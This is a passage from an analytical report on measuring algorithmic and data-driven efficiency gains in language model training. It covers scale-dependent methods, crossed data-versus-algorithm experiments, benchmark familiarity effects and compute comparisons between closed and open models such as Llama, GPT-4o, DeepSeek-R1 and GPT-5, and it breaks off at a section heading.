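The team also reversed four of the improvements at once: the position encoding, the normalization, the activation function (SwiGLU) and the schedule. Multiplying the separate factors predicts a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was only 1.33-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than in a Model T. Removing one component leaves behind others that were chosen to work with it, so its separate factor overstates its contribution.

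The size of this effect is uncertain. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of several sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction.

When the team added the switch from the LSTM, an older recurrent network, to the transformer, the total came to 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate factors predicts 21.7-fold. This prediction and the earlier one are both too high by a factor of about 2.7, so the second comparison is hardly independent evidence that the changes interact.

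Together, the measured improvements therefore explain less than a tenfold gain. The researchers took estimates for three other improvements from earlier work, which put the gain at up to 2-fold for mixture of experts, about 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Those multiply to just under 10, so the combined gain from all the improvements is below 100-fold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

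### Two changes that pay more at larger scale

The researchers then tested whether the factors depend on scale. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. A transformer uses attention, which lets it draw directly on any earlier token in its input. The team trained both at eight sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer and 11 million for the LSTM.

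To match the loss the transformer reached with 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute. To match the transformer's loss at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it needed 26 times as much. Moving from the first loss level to the second took about 30 times more compute for the transformer and about 124 times more for the LSTM. A November 2026 revision of the paper changed the two gaps to 7.9 and 29, so the gap still grows with compute. The gap between the modern transformer and the one with four improvements reversed changed much less, so those four improvements seem to be worth about the same at any scale.

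The other scale-dependent change is in how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the number of parameters and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this "Chinchilla rebalancing" from published formulas instead of training models to test it. As compute increases, the efficiency lost by following the older advice first shrinks and then grows.

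Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the 2023 frontier. At that scale, the transformer contributes a factor of 725, the rebalancing 3.7 and everything else 2.6, for a combined gain of about 6,930. Their abstract for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML attributes close to 90% of the gain, measured in logarithms, to scale-dependent changes. The November revision lowered the total to 3,360, with 88% from the same two changes. Its sensitivity analysis gives totals from 485 to 35,860, a range that includes the 22,000 they set out to explain.

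*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, compares the gains from the same algorithmic improvements when compute grows and when it stays fixed. In the paper's first version, the improvements made between 2017 and 2025 amount to a 21,400-fold gain if compute grows as it did historically, but only a 155-fold gain if it stays at 10^18 FLOP.

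### How a shared method can look like a private advantage

Suppose Lab A and Lab B use the same transformer recipe, but A has ten times the compute. An analyst measures both against the LSTM. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew about 2.6-fold for each tenfold rise in compute, so the analyst puts A's effective compute at 26 times B's and attributes 29% of the gap, measured on a log scale, to better algorithms at A.

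But B already knows everything A knows, so reading all of A's research notes would not help it. B would catch up if it had as many chips as A. Measured against the transformer's own curve, A's lead is tenfold and comes entirely from compute.

Analysts no longer use LSTMs as the baseline, but the same error can arise with any baseline that improves less steeply with compute than the recipe the rivals share. Mertens and colleagues fitted a single slope to models from a two-and-a-half-year period, and Ho, Denain and colleagues took their slope from Llama models that don't use mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture of experts as a constant factor of two, but Forethought cites two studies in which it grows with compute. The studies disagree about its size, with one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10^20 FLOP. If the gain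 grows and two labs both use mixture of experts, comparing them with the Llama curve will make the lab that trains with more compute look more efficient.

The size of the error depends on the method and on how far apart the labs are in compute. The transformer is an extreme case. *Model Carving* (2026) describes a recent method in which a transformer adjusts its own structure during training. For models that reuse the same layers several times, the method's efficiency factor rose from 1.33 at 140 million parameters to 1.71 at 1.3 billion. With text in proportion to size, that is about an 86-fold increase in compute. The table shows how much better the larger lab's recipe would wrongly appear in each case, if the growth is steady:

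| Difference in compute | Advantage grows like the transformer's over the LSTM | Advantage grows like Model Carving's |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.6× | 1.06× |
| 10 times | 2.6× | 1.14× |
| 100 times | 6.8× | 1.3× |

The error is therefore modest for two leading labs with a threefold difference in compute, unless the shared method is as unusual as the transformer. It can be large in comparisons between a leading lab and a university or start-up.

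The time between measurements matters too. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, using better algorithms. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the gain from algorithms is 3.3-fold. If the company instead used the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP, and the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, the gain is 2.5-fold.

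One year's growth in compute has inflated the gain only modestly, but the distortion can be much larger over several years. In another of Davidson's invented examples, mixture of experts gives a 1.1-fold gain when researchers discover it and a 4-fold gain after training runs have grown a thousandfold. Davidson guesses that scale dependence adds little to AI companies' own figures because they re-measure every few months, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

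Davidson's argument about whether AI research could accelerate without more chips also applies to comparisons between labs. Suppose two labs make the same discoveries in a year, but only one triples its compute. With the numbers from the first example, the lab that tripled its compute would report a 3.3-fold gain and the other a 2.5-fold gain. Published efficiency gains are therefore comparable only if the labs measure them over the same interval and at the same amount of compute.

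A lab with more compute may also have an advantage in finding methods whose benefit depends on scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes experiments on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, in which three methods that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. That figure may not be a pure saving in FLOP, because one of the methods, FlashAttention, speeds up the calculation without reducing the number of operations. Drawing on earlier literature, Josephson puts the largest gains, such as the transformer's, at 10- to 50-fold and argues that they appear only with enough compute. A lab that can run experiments on hundreds of chips may notice a method that a smaller lab would test once and discard.

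Josephson cites Davidson's objection that researchers might be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments. Reflection AI's results partly support this. The company tested changes on a series of models from 300 million to 6 billion parameters, and the loss of its final model, Beam (23 billion active parameters), matched the prediction. But it found little signal in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters, so even the smaller experiments need fairly large models.

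### How far the results can be trusted

That threshold is about 140 times the size of the model in the single-component ablations by Gundlach and colleagues. A factor of 1.09 or 1.17 measured on a model that small is weak evidence about large models. The gap between the LSTM and the transformer is much bigger and easier to detect, so the concern there is the extrapolation.

The LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the headline totals apply at 10^22 to 10^23. Epoch AI calls this a heroic extrapolation over five orders of magnitude and notes that scale dependence might itself change with scale. The November revision raised the two measured gaps by about a quarter and a tenth but halved the extrapolated total, which shows how sensitive the total is. The calculation also stops well short of the largest models, because it takes its frontier from the trend for notable models in general.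 Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

A better-tuned LSTM might also have kept up with the transformer for longer. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas many researchers have spent years tuning transformers. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. That drop is two-thirds of the difference between the two loss levels at which the team measured the transformer's advantage. The researchers concede that better settings could shrink the gaps or even change how they grow with scale.

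The study did not test data quality or post-training, two likely sources of a lab's lead. All its models learned from the same collection of web text. Forethought considers it likely that reinforcement learning for reasoning yields larger gains at larger scale, because a model must already solve some problems before it can learn from rewards. Small models also stop improving at a much lower level. If so, two labs that follow the same published method could get very different results. But no one has measured an efficiency factor for this kind of training at different amounts of compute.

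Scale dependence can't explain all recent progress either. In early 2026, Epoch AI noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was a more likely explanation.

### Why a developer's ablations rarely transfer to a rival

Developers run ablations to choose their training recipes, and those that release open-weight models publish some of the results. Reflection AI tested every change to Beam's algorithms, pre-training data and number formats on its series of models, and accepted a change only if it reliably saved compute across sizes. It sometimes combined many changes and trained the next-largest model to catch interactions that tests of single changes miss.

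Several other 2026 papers report efficiency factors or the curves used to calculate them. In the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), a new architecture is 1.74 times as efficient as OLMo 3, a fully open model, when its developers use the best settings found at each compute budget. In a separate ablation, adding connections between distant layers of a model with about a billion parameters lowered the loss by 0.032 while using 0.05% more compute.

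Some advantages shrink or disappear as models grow. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) studied models that pass text through a central block of layers repeatedly. One version enlarged only the central block and kept the layers before and after it at a fixed size, and at the largest budgets it needed more compute than the baseline. Another version's early advantage peaked and then declined. A developer who tested either version only on small models could adopt a change that does little for a large model or harms it.

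A curve that fits the small models almost perfectly may not settle what happens at larger scale. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compared three architectures and fitted the results with two equations. One gives each architecture its own exponents, so that its advantage can grow or shrink with scale, and the other gives all three the same exponents. The first fits the measured losses with an R² of at least 0.998, where 1 is perfect. The predictions run up to 10^23 FLOP, where the choice of equation can matter much more than it does for the trained models.

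Most claims about new methods have weaker support than this. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found 73 claims of a new architecture or training method. Only 19 came with a controlled comparison, in which the developer trained models with and without the change at the same size and on the same data. For another 20, the comparison changed other things too, and 34 had no comparison. None of the 26 reports from 2024 onward gives results from more than one training run, so readers can't tell how much of a small gain is luck. Language models classified the claims, and a script checked their quotations, but no human had checked their judgements.

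A controlled comparison gives evidence about only one training recipe. Türkoğlu cites a 2021 study by Narang and colleagues, who tried many proposed changes to the transformer in one shared implementation and found that most didn't help. A 2026 follow-up found the same for models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. When a change does help, the measured gain can vary between studies. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from rotary position encoding at 44%, Josephson's team at 70%, and an earlier group at 10–30%.

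A method's value can depend on the architecture around it. The Adam optimizer makes transformers more efficient, yet the developers of most leading LSTMs preferred other optimizers. A method's value can also depend on the supply of data. Beam's training repeated some sources several times, whereas a smaller test model would normally see mostly fresh text from the same sources. Reflection AI therefore shrank the datasets for its test models so that they repeated text about as often as the final run would. A change chosen under those conditions might be worth much less to a rival with more unique text.

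A rival may also have its own solution to the same problem. Suppose Lab A's ablation shows that a method makes its recipe 1.7 times as efficient. If Lab B already uses a different method that provides most of the same gain, adopting A's might save B only 10% of its compute, and A's method explains little of the gap between them. Multiplying all of A's published factors would exaggerate its lead even more, because the factors overlap with each other as well as with what B already does. Measuring the method's value to B would require testing it in B's recipe, which only B can do if it is a closed lab.

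## Training experiments that isolate data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text, so their ablations couldn't show what better text is worth. A crossed design can. The researcher takes several sets of algorithms and several datasets, trains a model on every combination and compares the scores. In this invented example, both changes help:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
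| Old algorithms | 30% | 38% |
| New algorithms | 34% | 42% |

The new data add 8 points with either set of algorithms, and the new algorithms add 4 points on either dataset. These effects add up, so there is only one sensible way to divide the 12-point gain. If the model with both changes had scored 50% instead of 42%, 8 points of its gain would have come from the interaction between the two changes.

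### Seven years of public algorithms and data

An experiment published in September 2026 applied this design to the years 2019 to 2025. For each year, it used one openly documented model to represent the algorithms and one public dataset to represent the data. The models range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger and more carefully filtered selection from the whole web.

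The researchers trained models with five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. For each combination, they looked for the best model size at that budget and tuned the learning rate. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because losses on different texts aren't comparable.

At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data made training 12 times as efficient, while switching from the 2019 algorithms to the 2025 algorithms made it 3.7 times as efficient. Those gains average out to a factor of 1.51 a year for data and 1.24 a year for algorithms. The researchers also trained one model for each of the 49 combinations of algorithms and data at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. The sum of a separate effect for algorithms and one for data explained 88% of the variance in scores. The other 12% includes noise as well as interactions between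 algorithms and data, since each combination had only one training run.

The efficiency factors fit together less neatly than the scores. If the two gains were independent, a model with both should be 12 × 3.7 = 44 times as efficient as the 2019 baseline. But the researchers measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, which comes to only about 15-fold over six years. The credit therefore depends on which change one adds first:

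| Order of adding | Credited to data | Credited to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12× (92%) | 1.25× (8%) |
| Algorithms first | 4× (52%) | 3.7× (48%) |
| Average of the two orders | 72% | 28% |

One possible reason is that a model with both improvements needs only 7 × 10^17 FLOP to match the baseline, and the newer algorithms may do little for such a small run. The data improvement still contributes more than the algorithmic one, whichever is added first, but the margin is very uncertain.

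The choice of test also affects the result. Models trained on the Pile did much worse on OLMES than models trained on OpenWebText, an older dataset. The Pile draws on 22 sources, including patents, medical papers and parliamentary debates, which probably don't help much with simple multiple-choice questions in English. The researchers expect the Pile to do better than OpenWebText at larger scale because OpenWebText is so small.

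They also warn against concluding that work on algorithms hardly mattered. Their largest run used about one 330,000th of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. Small models have little capacity to spare, so they may gain more from clean data than large ones do. Many new algorithms also make large runs possible without reducing the compute that small ones need, for example by keeping training stable or using memory more efficiently. A small experiment can't detect that benefit. The experiment also leaves out post-training, synthetic data and newly collected text. Most of the datasets are different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so the 12-fold gain comes largely from better extraction and filtering.

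### Why the effects can add up and still depend on scale

The additive result may seem to conflict with the evidence that some algorithms become more valuable with scale. But additivity means only that, at a given compute budget, new algorithms help about as much on old data as on new data. Both can be true if

score = a(algorithms, compute) + d(data, compute)

because each term can change with compute without depending on the other. The researchers completed the grid at only one budget, so it couldn't have shown a change with scale.

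The grid also excludes the two changes behind most of the scale-dependent gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated. The first is the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, which is missing because GPT-2 is already a transformer. The second is the improvement in how to divide compute between a bigger model and more text. The researchers looked for the best model size for every combination, so even the 2019 algorithms benefited from later findings on that division.

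### Comparing datasets at larger scale

Experiments with fixed algorithms have tested data at much larger scale. DataComp-LM, a competition launched in 2024, gave entrants 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and a fixed training recipe, so they competed only on their choice of data. The organizers' own selection, DCLM-Baseline, became a standard for comparison. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from researchers at Apple, reports results from more than 500 models trained with up to about 10^22 FLOP. These results imply that DCLM-Baseline is about 2.6 times as efficient as the lightly filtered text it came from.

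Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens from each of three public datasets. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the average scores on ten tasks were 60.1 for Nvidia's own Nemotron-CC, 57.0 for DCLM-Baseline and 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu. This spread was larger than the gain from the paper's new architecture. Each run took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly 5,000 times as much as the largest runs in the crossed experiment. All three datasets came out in 2024, so comparing them is also more like comparing rival labs than comparing 2019 data with 2025 data would be.

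Which dataset is best can depend on how much compute a lab has. The Apple researchers ranked the documents in Nemotron-CC and varied the share they kept. Keeping the top 3% worked best at 10^20 FLOP, the top 10% at around 10^22 and the top 30% at 10^23. They fitted this curve:

best share to keep (in %) = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25

If the curve continued, filtering would stop helping at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which some current models exceed, but the researchers don't claim that it continues that far. They also found that the best share rises much more slowly when developers train a model of fixed size on more text, as many do to keep it cheap to run.

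Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, put the crossover far higher. They filtered a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl in five ways and trained models on each version for many passes. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best with no filter. Some also benefited from extra documents with the words in random order. From experiments with larger samples, the researchers predict that the full 240 trillion tokens could beat a standard filtered version at around 10^30 FLOP, roughly 3,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 3's training compute. Nemotron-CC had already lost most of its junk before the Apple researchers began, which helps explain the gap between the two crossover points.

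Filtering also has a bigger downside when it leaves too little text. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), models trained only on the highest-quality tier got worse beyond about 10^21 FLOP, apparently because they had seen the same documents too often. But the amount of repetition that models can tolerate varies. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that training for many passes on a small, dense selection of German text still beat training on new, randomly sampled text.

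A strict filter that helps a small lab could hold back a lab with a hundred times the compute. Ranking two labs' datasets therefore requires specifying the size of the model they will train, so a crossed comparison at small scale is a poor guide to the leading models.

### Data that resembles the test

A dataset can raise a benchmark score by teaching a model more in general or by resembling the test. Developers often choose data by training models on different selections and comparing their benchmark scores, so some resemblance is almost inevitable. DataComp-LM chose the examples for its filter this way.

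The Apple researchers deliberately targeted ten benchmarks. Their method ranks web documents by how similar they are to those benchmarks' training examples and keeps the top tenth. It was 1.8 times as efficient as DCLM-Baseline on the ten benchmarks. In a larger run, the model trained on the targeted data scored 66.5% on them, and the one trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 64.8%. On 39 other benchmarks, the scores were 44.2% for the targeted data and 46.3% for DCLM-Baseline. Which dataset is better therefore depends on the test. Even among the ten targeted benchmarks, the gain over unfiltered text ranged from 1.8-fold on Winogrande, a test of common sense, to 10.4-fold on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

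Leaked test questions don't explain this effect, because the results hardly changed when the researchers removed text that overlapped with the test questions from one of their two data pools. But the effect does mean that data quality has no single efficiency factor. The 12-fold gain in the crossed experiment probably includes some of this effect, because the makers of recent datasets used similar benchmarks to choose their filters.

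Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, proposed giving every model the same practice before testing it as a remedy. They split 56 models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, into those trained before and after November 2023. At equal pre-training compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then trained all 56 on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, or on about 600,000 mathematics problems. Both gaps shrank to half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

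The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse by giving some copies of the older models a little of this practice. Those copies outperformed the untreated ones by about as much as the newer models had led the older ones, and the lead disappeared when both groups practiced more. On two other tests, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, there was no gap between old and new models until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The newer models then led by more than 11 points. They were evidently better at answering multiple-choice questions, but didn't necessarily have more knowledge.

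The same adjustment changes comparisons between developers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared Pythia, a family of open research models, with Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 and Meta's Llama 2. Qwen 1.5, whose developers had included question-and-answer material in pre-training, was clearly ahead at first. After equal practice, the three families followed nearly the same curve. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same problem on MMLU-Pro, the test Mertens and colleagues used to estimate developer effects. Those effects may therefore partly reflect familiarity with multiple-choice tests.

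Whether to remove this advantage depends on what the comparison is meant to show. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues liken it to the advantage of runners who had trained at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organizers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. A lab that prepares its model for programming makes it more useful for programming, and customers don't care whether the skill came from general ability or practice. But if a rival could close the gap with a few days of fine-tuning, the gap is weak evidence of which lab is better at building models.

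Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, training 61 models for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The average agreement between rankings on different benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A good part of the difference between benchmark rankings therefore seems to come from unequal preparation.

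The result can depend on the practice material, though. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the practice dataset. They replaced that dataset with reinforcement learning on the test questions. This method gives the model one correct answer, then rewards it for matching the majority of its own attempts. Before this training, reasoning versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the original by 27 points on average. Afterwards the gap nearly disappeared, except for a version trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1, which stayed ahead.

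Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity. That may go too far, because their adjustment is itself a form of reasoning training and could give the original model the ability it is meant to control for. All these methods also require retraining the models, which is easy with open-weight models, but outsiders can't freely retrain the closed models at the frontier.

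### The argument that most algorithmic progress is data progress

In August 2025 the researcher Beren Millidge argued that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from data. Epoch AI considers his argument the best case for that view. Developers have moved from training on almost uncurated web pages to training on heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to perform. One of Millidge's examples is Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. He compares the change to the difference between a child who takes an exam unprepared and one whose parents have drilled it for years.

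The example doesn't separate data from compute, since Qwen3's dataset is also bigger, and training on more text takes more compute. Millidge admitted that he was relying more on experience than on detailed evidence. He suggested training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute, and said he expected the data to matter more. The 2026 experiment came out as he predicted, though only at small scale.

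Data aimed at mathematics or multiple-choice questions can raise scores on such tests without making a model much better at predicting ordinary text. Some people objected that the gain Gundlach and colleagues had traced to algorithms left a factor of only about 3 for data (their revised total leaves 6.5), but these figures measure how well models predict text, so they can miss some of the benefit of such data.

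Epoch AI agrees that algorithms alone can't plausibly explain the fastest estimates of progress. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and the two models' algorithms don't look that different. But some studies that try to exclude synthetic data and distilled models still find very rapid progress, which is hard to explain if the gains come from data. Epoch AI concludes that data quality and scale-dependent algorithms both matter, but isn't sure that either can account for the fastest estimates.

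Other readers accepted Millidge's claim but replied that progress from data still counts. A company that can identify a valuable skill, build training material for it and train the next model on that material could keep improving its models for a long time. This process might also give a lab a more lasting lead than an algorithm would, because a rival can copy an algorithm from a paper but would have to rebuild the data.

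### Why outsiders can't measure a closed lab's data

A dispute about Gopher, which DeepMind described in 2021, shows how little an outsider can conclude. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on an essay about algorithmic progress, points out that Gopher matched two 2023 model families, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, on HellaSwag with roughly a tenth of the compute. It presents this as a large gain without distillation or synthetic data, although nothing in DeepMind's paper obviously explained it.

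The essay's author replied that the data could explain it, but that unpublished techniques or better-tuned settings were plausible too. Gopher's training collection had 2.7 terabytes of news and 2.1 terabytes of text from books, about 20 times as much book text as in the Pile, which both of the other families used. To settle the question, someone would have to train a Pythia model on DeepMind's books and news, which DeepMind never released.

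In that case DeepMind at least published the size of each source and its share of the training mix. The leading closed labs seldom publish even that today. Outsiders usually don't know which books and websites a lab has licensed, how it filtered them, how much synthetic text it added, or the order in which it trained the model on the data. They can often test a rumored algorithm on public data, but they can't test a dataset that the lab keeps secret.

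Reinforcement learning makes the effect of data even harder to isolate. Its data consist largely of tasks with a way to check the result, such as a copy of a shopping website on which the model must place an order. Labs rarely publish these tasks either. The effect of the tasks also depends strongly on the algorithms, because the tasks and the training method are useless without each other. Even a researcher with full access to two labs, who could test each lab's training method on both labs' tasks, might find that most of the gain came from the combination of method and tasks.

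Labs' spending on data is some indirect evidence that data matter, since the labs evidently expect the data to be worth the money. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including tasks for reinforcement learning. Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had revenue of over $1 billion as of August 2025.

But these figures can't show whose data are better. Suppliers can sell similar material to several labs, which improves all their models without creating a gap between them. A lab can also spend heavily on tasks that teach its model little, while another generates useful text cheaply with its own models or trains on a rival's outputs.

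## Comparing pairs of models, with open models as the yardstick

A lab can keep its data and methods secret, but it has to let customers use its models. Outsiders can so compare a closed model with an open-weight one whose developer has published its size, the amount of training text and much of how it was trained. If the open model does nearly as well, the closed lab's secrets can't give it much of an advantage, unless the closed model needed far less compute.

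### The bounding argument

The closed lab's hidden advantage is the efficiency of its recipe divided by the efficiency of the published one, where efficiency is effective compute per unit of training compute.

Suppose the closed model's lead is worth twice the effective compute. If the two models used equal training compute, the hidden advantage is 2. If the closed model used four times as much, its recipe is only half as efficient as the published one. So the lead is an upper limit on the hidden advantage as long as the closed model used at least as much compute as the open one. If it used a tenth as much, the hidden advantage is 20, so the recipes can differ greatly even when the lead is narrow.

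People could apply this argument to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Meta reported 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and described a conservative recipe with a conventional architecture. The model scored close to the best closed models of that summer. In online debates about algorithmic progress, some people concluded that the leading labs' secret methods were worth at most a factor of two over published work. They were arguing against the idea that recent improvements might together make training 1,000 times as efficient. A gain that large would have let a small company match Llama for well under a million dollars, and let a leading lab far surpass Llama with a full-sized training run, but neither had happened.

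This argument is convincing against a factor of 1,000 but much less so against a factor of 4, because it assumes the closed models used about as much compute as Llama. Outside estimates of the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-4o range from 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-4o and Llama were equally good, OpenAI's recipe was anywhere from slightly less efficient than Meta's to nearly four times as efficient.

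Evidence about GPT-4o's size makes the higher end more likely. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates that GPT-4o and its contemporaries are a quarter to an eighth of the size of GPT-4, which reportedly had 280 billion active parameters. If that ratio applies to active parameters, GPT-4o had at most 70 billion. At that size, OpenAI would have needed about 90 trillion training tokens to use as much compute as Meta used on Llama, or six times Meta's token count. But the sizes are guesses based on prices and speeds.

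The bound also covers only the methods used in released models. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, and OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September. OpenAI must already have been working on them in July, but no comparison with GPT-4o could have revealed that work. The argument also fails if the open model was trained on a closed model's outputs, because its score then partly depends on the closed model's secret methods.

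A family of open models is a better yardstick than a single model because it shows how scores rise with compute when the recipe stays nearly constant. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, ranging from 1 to 405 billion parameters. tmychow fitted a line through their scores and extended it to GPT-4.5, assuming that GPT-4.5 used about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 was on the line or slightly above it. If that assumption is right, OpenAI's recipe for GPT-4.5 was about as good as the one Meta had published the year before.

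If GPT-4.5 had used 4 × 10^27 FLOP, as Mertens and colleagues assumed, the same scores would put it well below the line. A reader of the essay pointed out that post-training had become more effective between generations, and perhaps more focused on the tests. GPT-4.5 may therefore have reached the line partly through better post-training.

### DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, many people saw a breakthrough in efficiency, and the compute estimates seem to support that view. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Its estimate for o1 is a speculative 4 × 10^25, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added relatively little post-training. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), o1 scores 142.7 and the May 2025 version of R1 scores 142.2. By these estimates, DeepSeek matched o1 with about a tenth of the compute,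 although the May version included several months of improvement after the January release.

Dario Amodei argued that same January that DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, was roughly on trend. The two readings differ mainly because they count from different dates. R1 came out about a month after the full version of o1, and a tenfold saving in a month would be extraordinary. But most of o1's compute went into GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, about seven months before V3. Over seven months, the expected saving is 2.2-fold at Amodei's rate of fourfold a year and 3.8-fold at a rate of tenfold a year.

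A tenfold saving would still put DeepSeek 2.6 to 4.5 times ahead of the trend. But GPT-4o is a closed model whose compute is uncertain, and the full range of estimates for it puts the saving between 2.5-fold and 12.5-fold. At the low end, DeepSeek would be about where the trend predicts, and at the high end it would be three to six times ahead.

A second pair of models favors DeepSeek. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has an index score of 142.0, nearly the same as the May version of R1. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP and labels the figure "likely". R1 came three months later and used about an eighth of that. If the compute needed for a given score falls tenfold a year, the expected saving over three months is less than twofold. The comparison strengthens the case that DeepSeek is unusually efficient but doesn't settle it, because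 even a "likely" figure can be off by a factor of ten.

On either reading, OpenAI had a secret, but it was easy to copy. Reasoning training took OpenAI only a small fraction of the compute it had used for GPT-4o, so a rival that already had a good base model could add it with little compute once it knew the method worked. R1 appeared about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and Epoch AI notes that several other labs also followed within months. A comparison would have found a large hidden advantage in October 2024, but little or none the following spring.

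### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Comparing two models from the same lab avoids some of the differences between rival labs. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 with many of the same researchers, much of the same software and the same access to private data. If the later model is better and used less compute, the improvement must come from something OpenAI changed between the two.

Estimates for GPT-5 center on 5 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI lists 6.6 × 10^25 in its database and labels the figure speculative. The biggest unknown is reinforcement learning, which may have used 10% to 200% as much compute as pre-training. That alone could change the total by a factor of 2.7 for the same pre-training run. If Epoch's figure is right and GPT-4.5 used 1.1 to 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP, the chip-based estimate, then GPT-4.5 used 1.7 to 7.4 times as much compute as GPT-5.

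GPT-5 came out a little over five months after GPT-4.5. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, OpenAI should have been able to match GPT-4.5 with 2.8 times less compute by then. The actual saving could have been larger or smaller, but GPT-5 was also better at coding and search, so OpenAI probably beat the trend.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model because that brought larger gains for the money. The new post-training methods weren't yet ready for a model as big as GPT-4.5, and scaling them up would have taken more experiments, more training tasks and more time than OpenAI had under pressure from competitors. Chips were also scarce. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the analyst Josh You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a 10^27 FLOP training run would have occupied at least 200,000 of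 them.

GPT-5's final training run was smaller, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used more compute to develop it, counting experiments. GPT-5 is therefore poor evidence that compute had stopped mattering.

Someone judging OpenAI by GPT-4.5 in spring 2025 would have called its recipe inefficient, but would have reached the opposite verdict from GPT-5 that autumn. Comparing the two models also can't show whether OpenAI was ahead of its rivals, since they may have made the same change at the same time.

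Open developers can make within-lab comparisons much cleaner. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models released with their training data, code and logs. Two of them were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. One is dense, meaning it uses all 32 billion of its parameters on every token, and the other is a mixture of experts that uses fewer than 5 billion at a time. The second model needed about a seventh of the compute, yet matched the first or came within a few points of it on every benchmark. Because the date, the lab, the pre-training data and the size of the saving are all known, most of the saving must come from the architecture.

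### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

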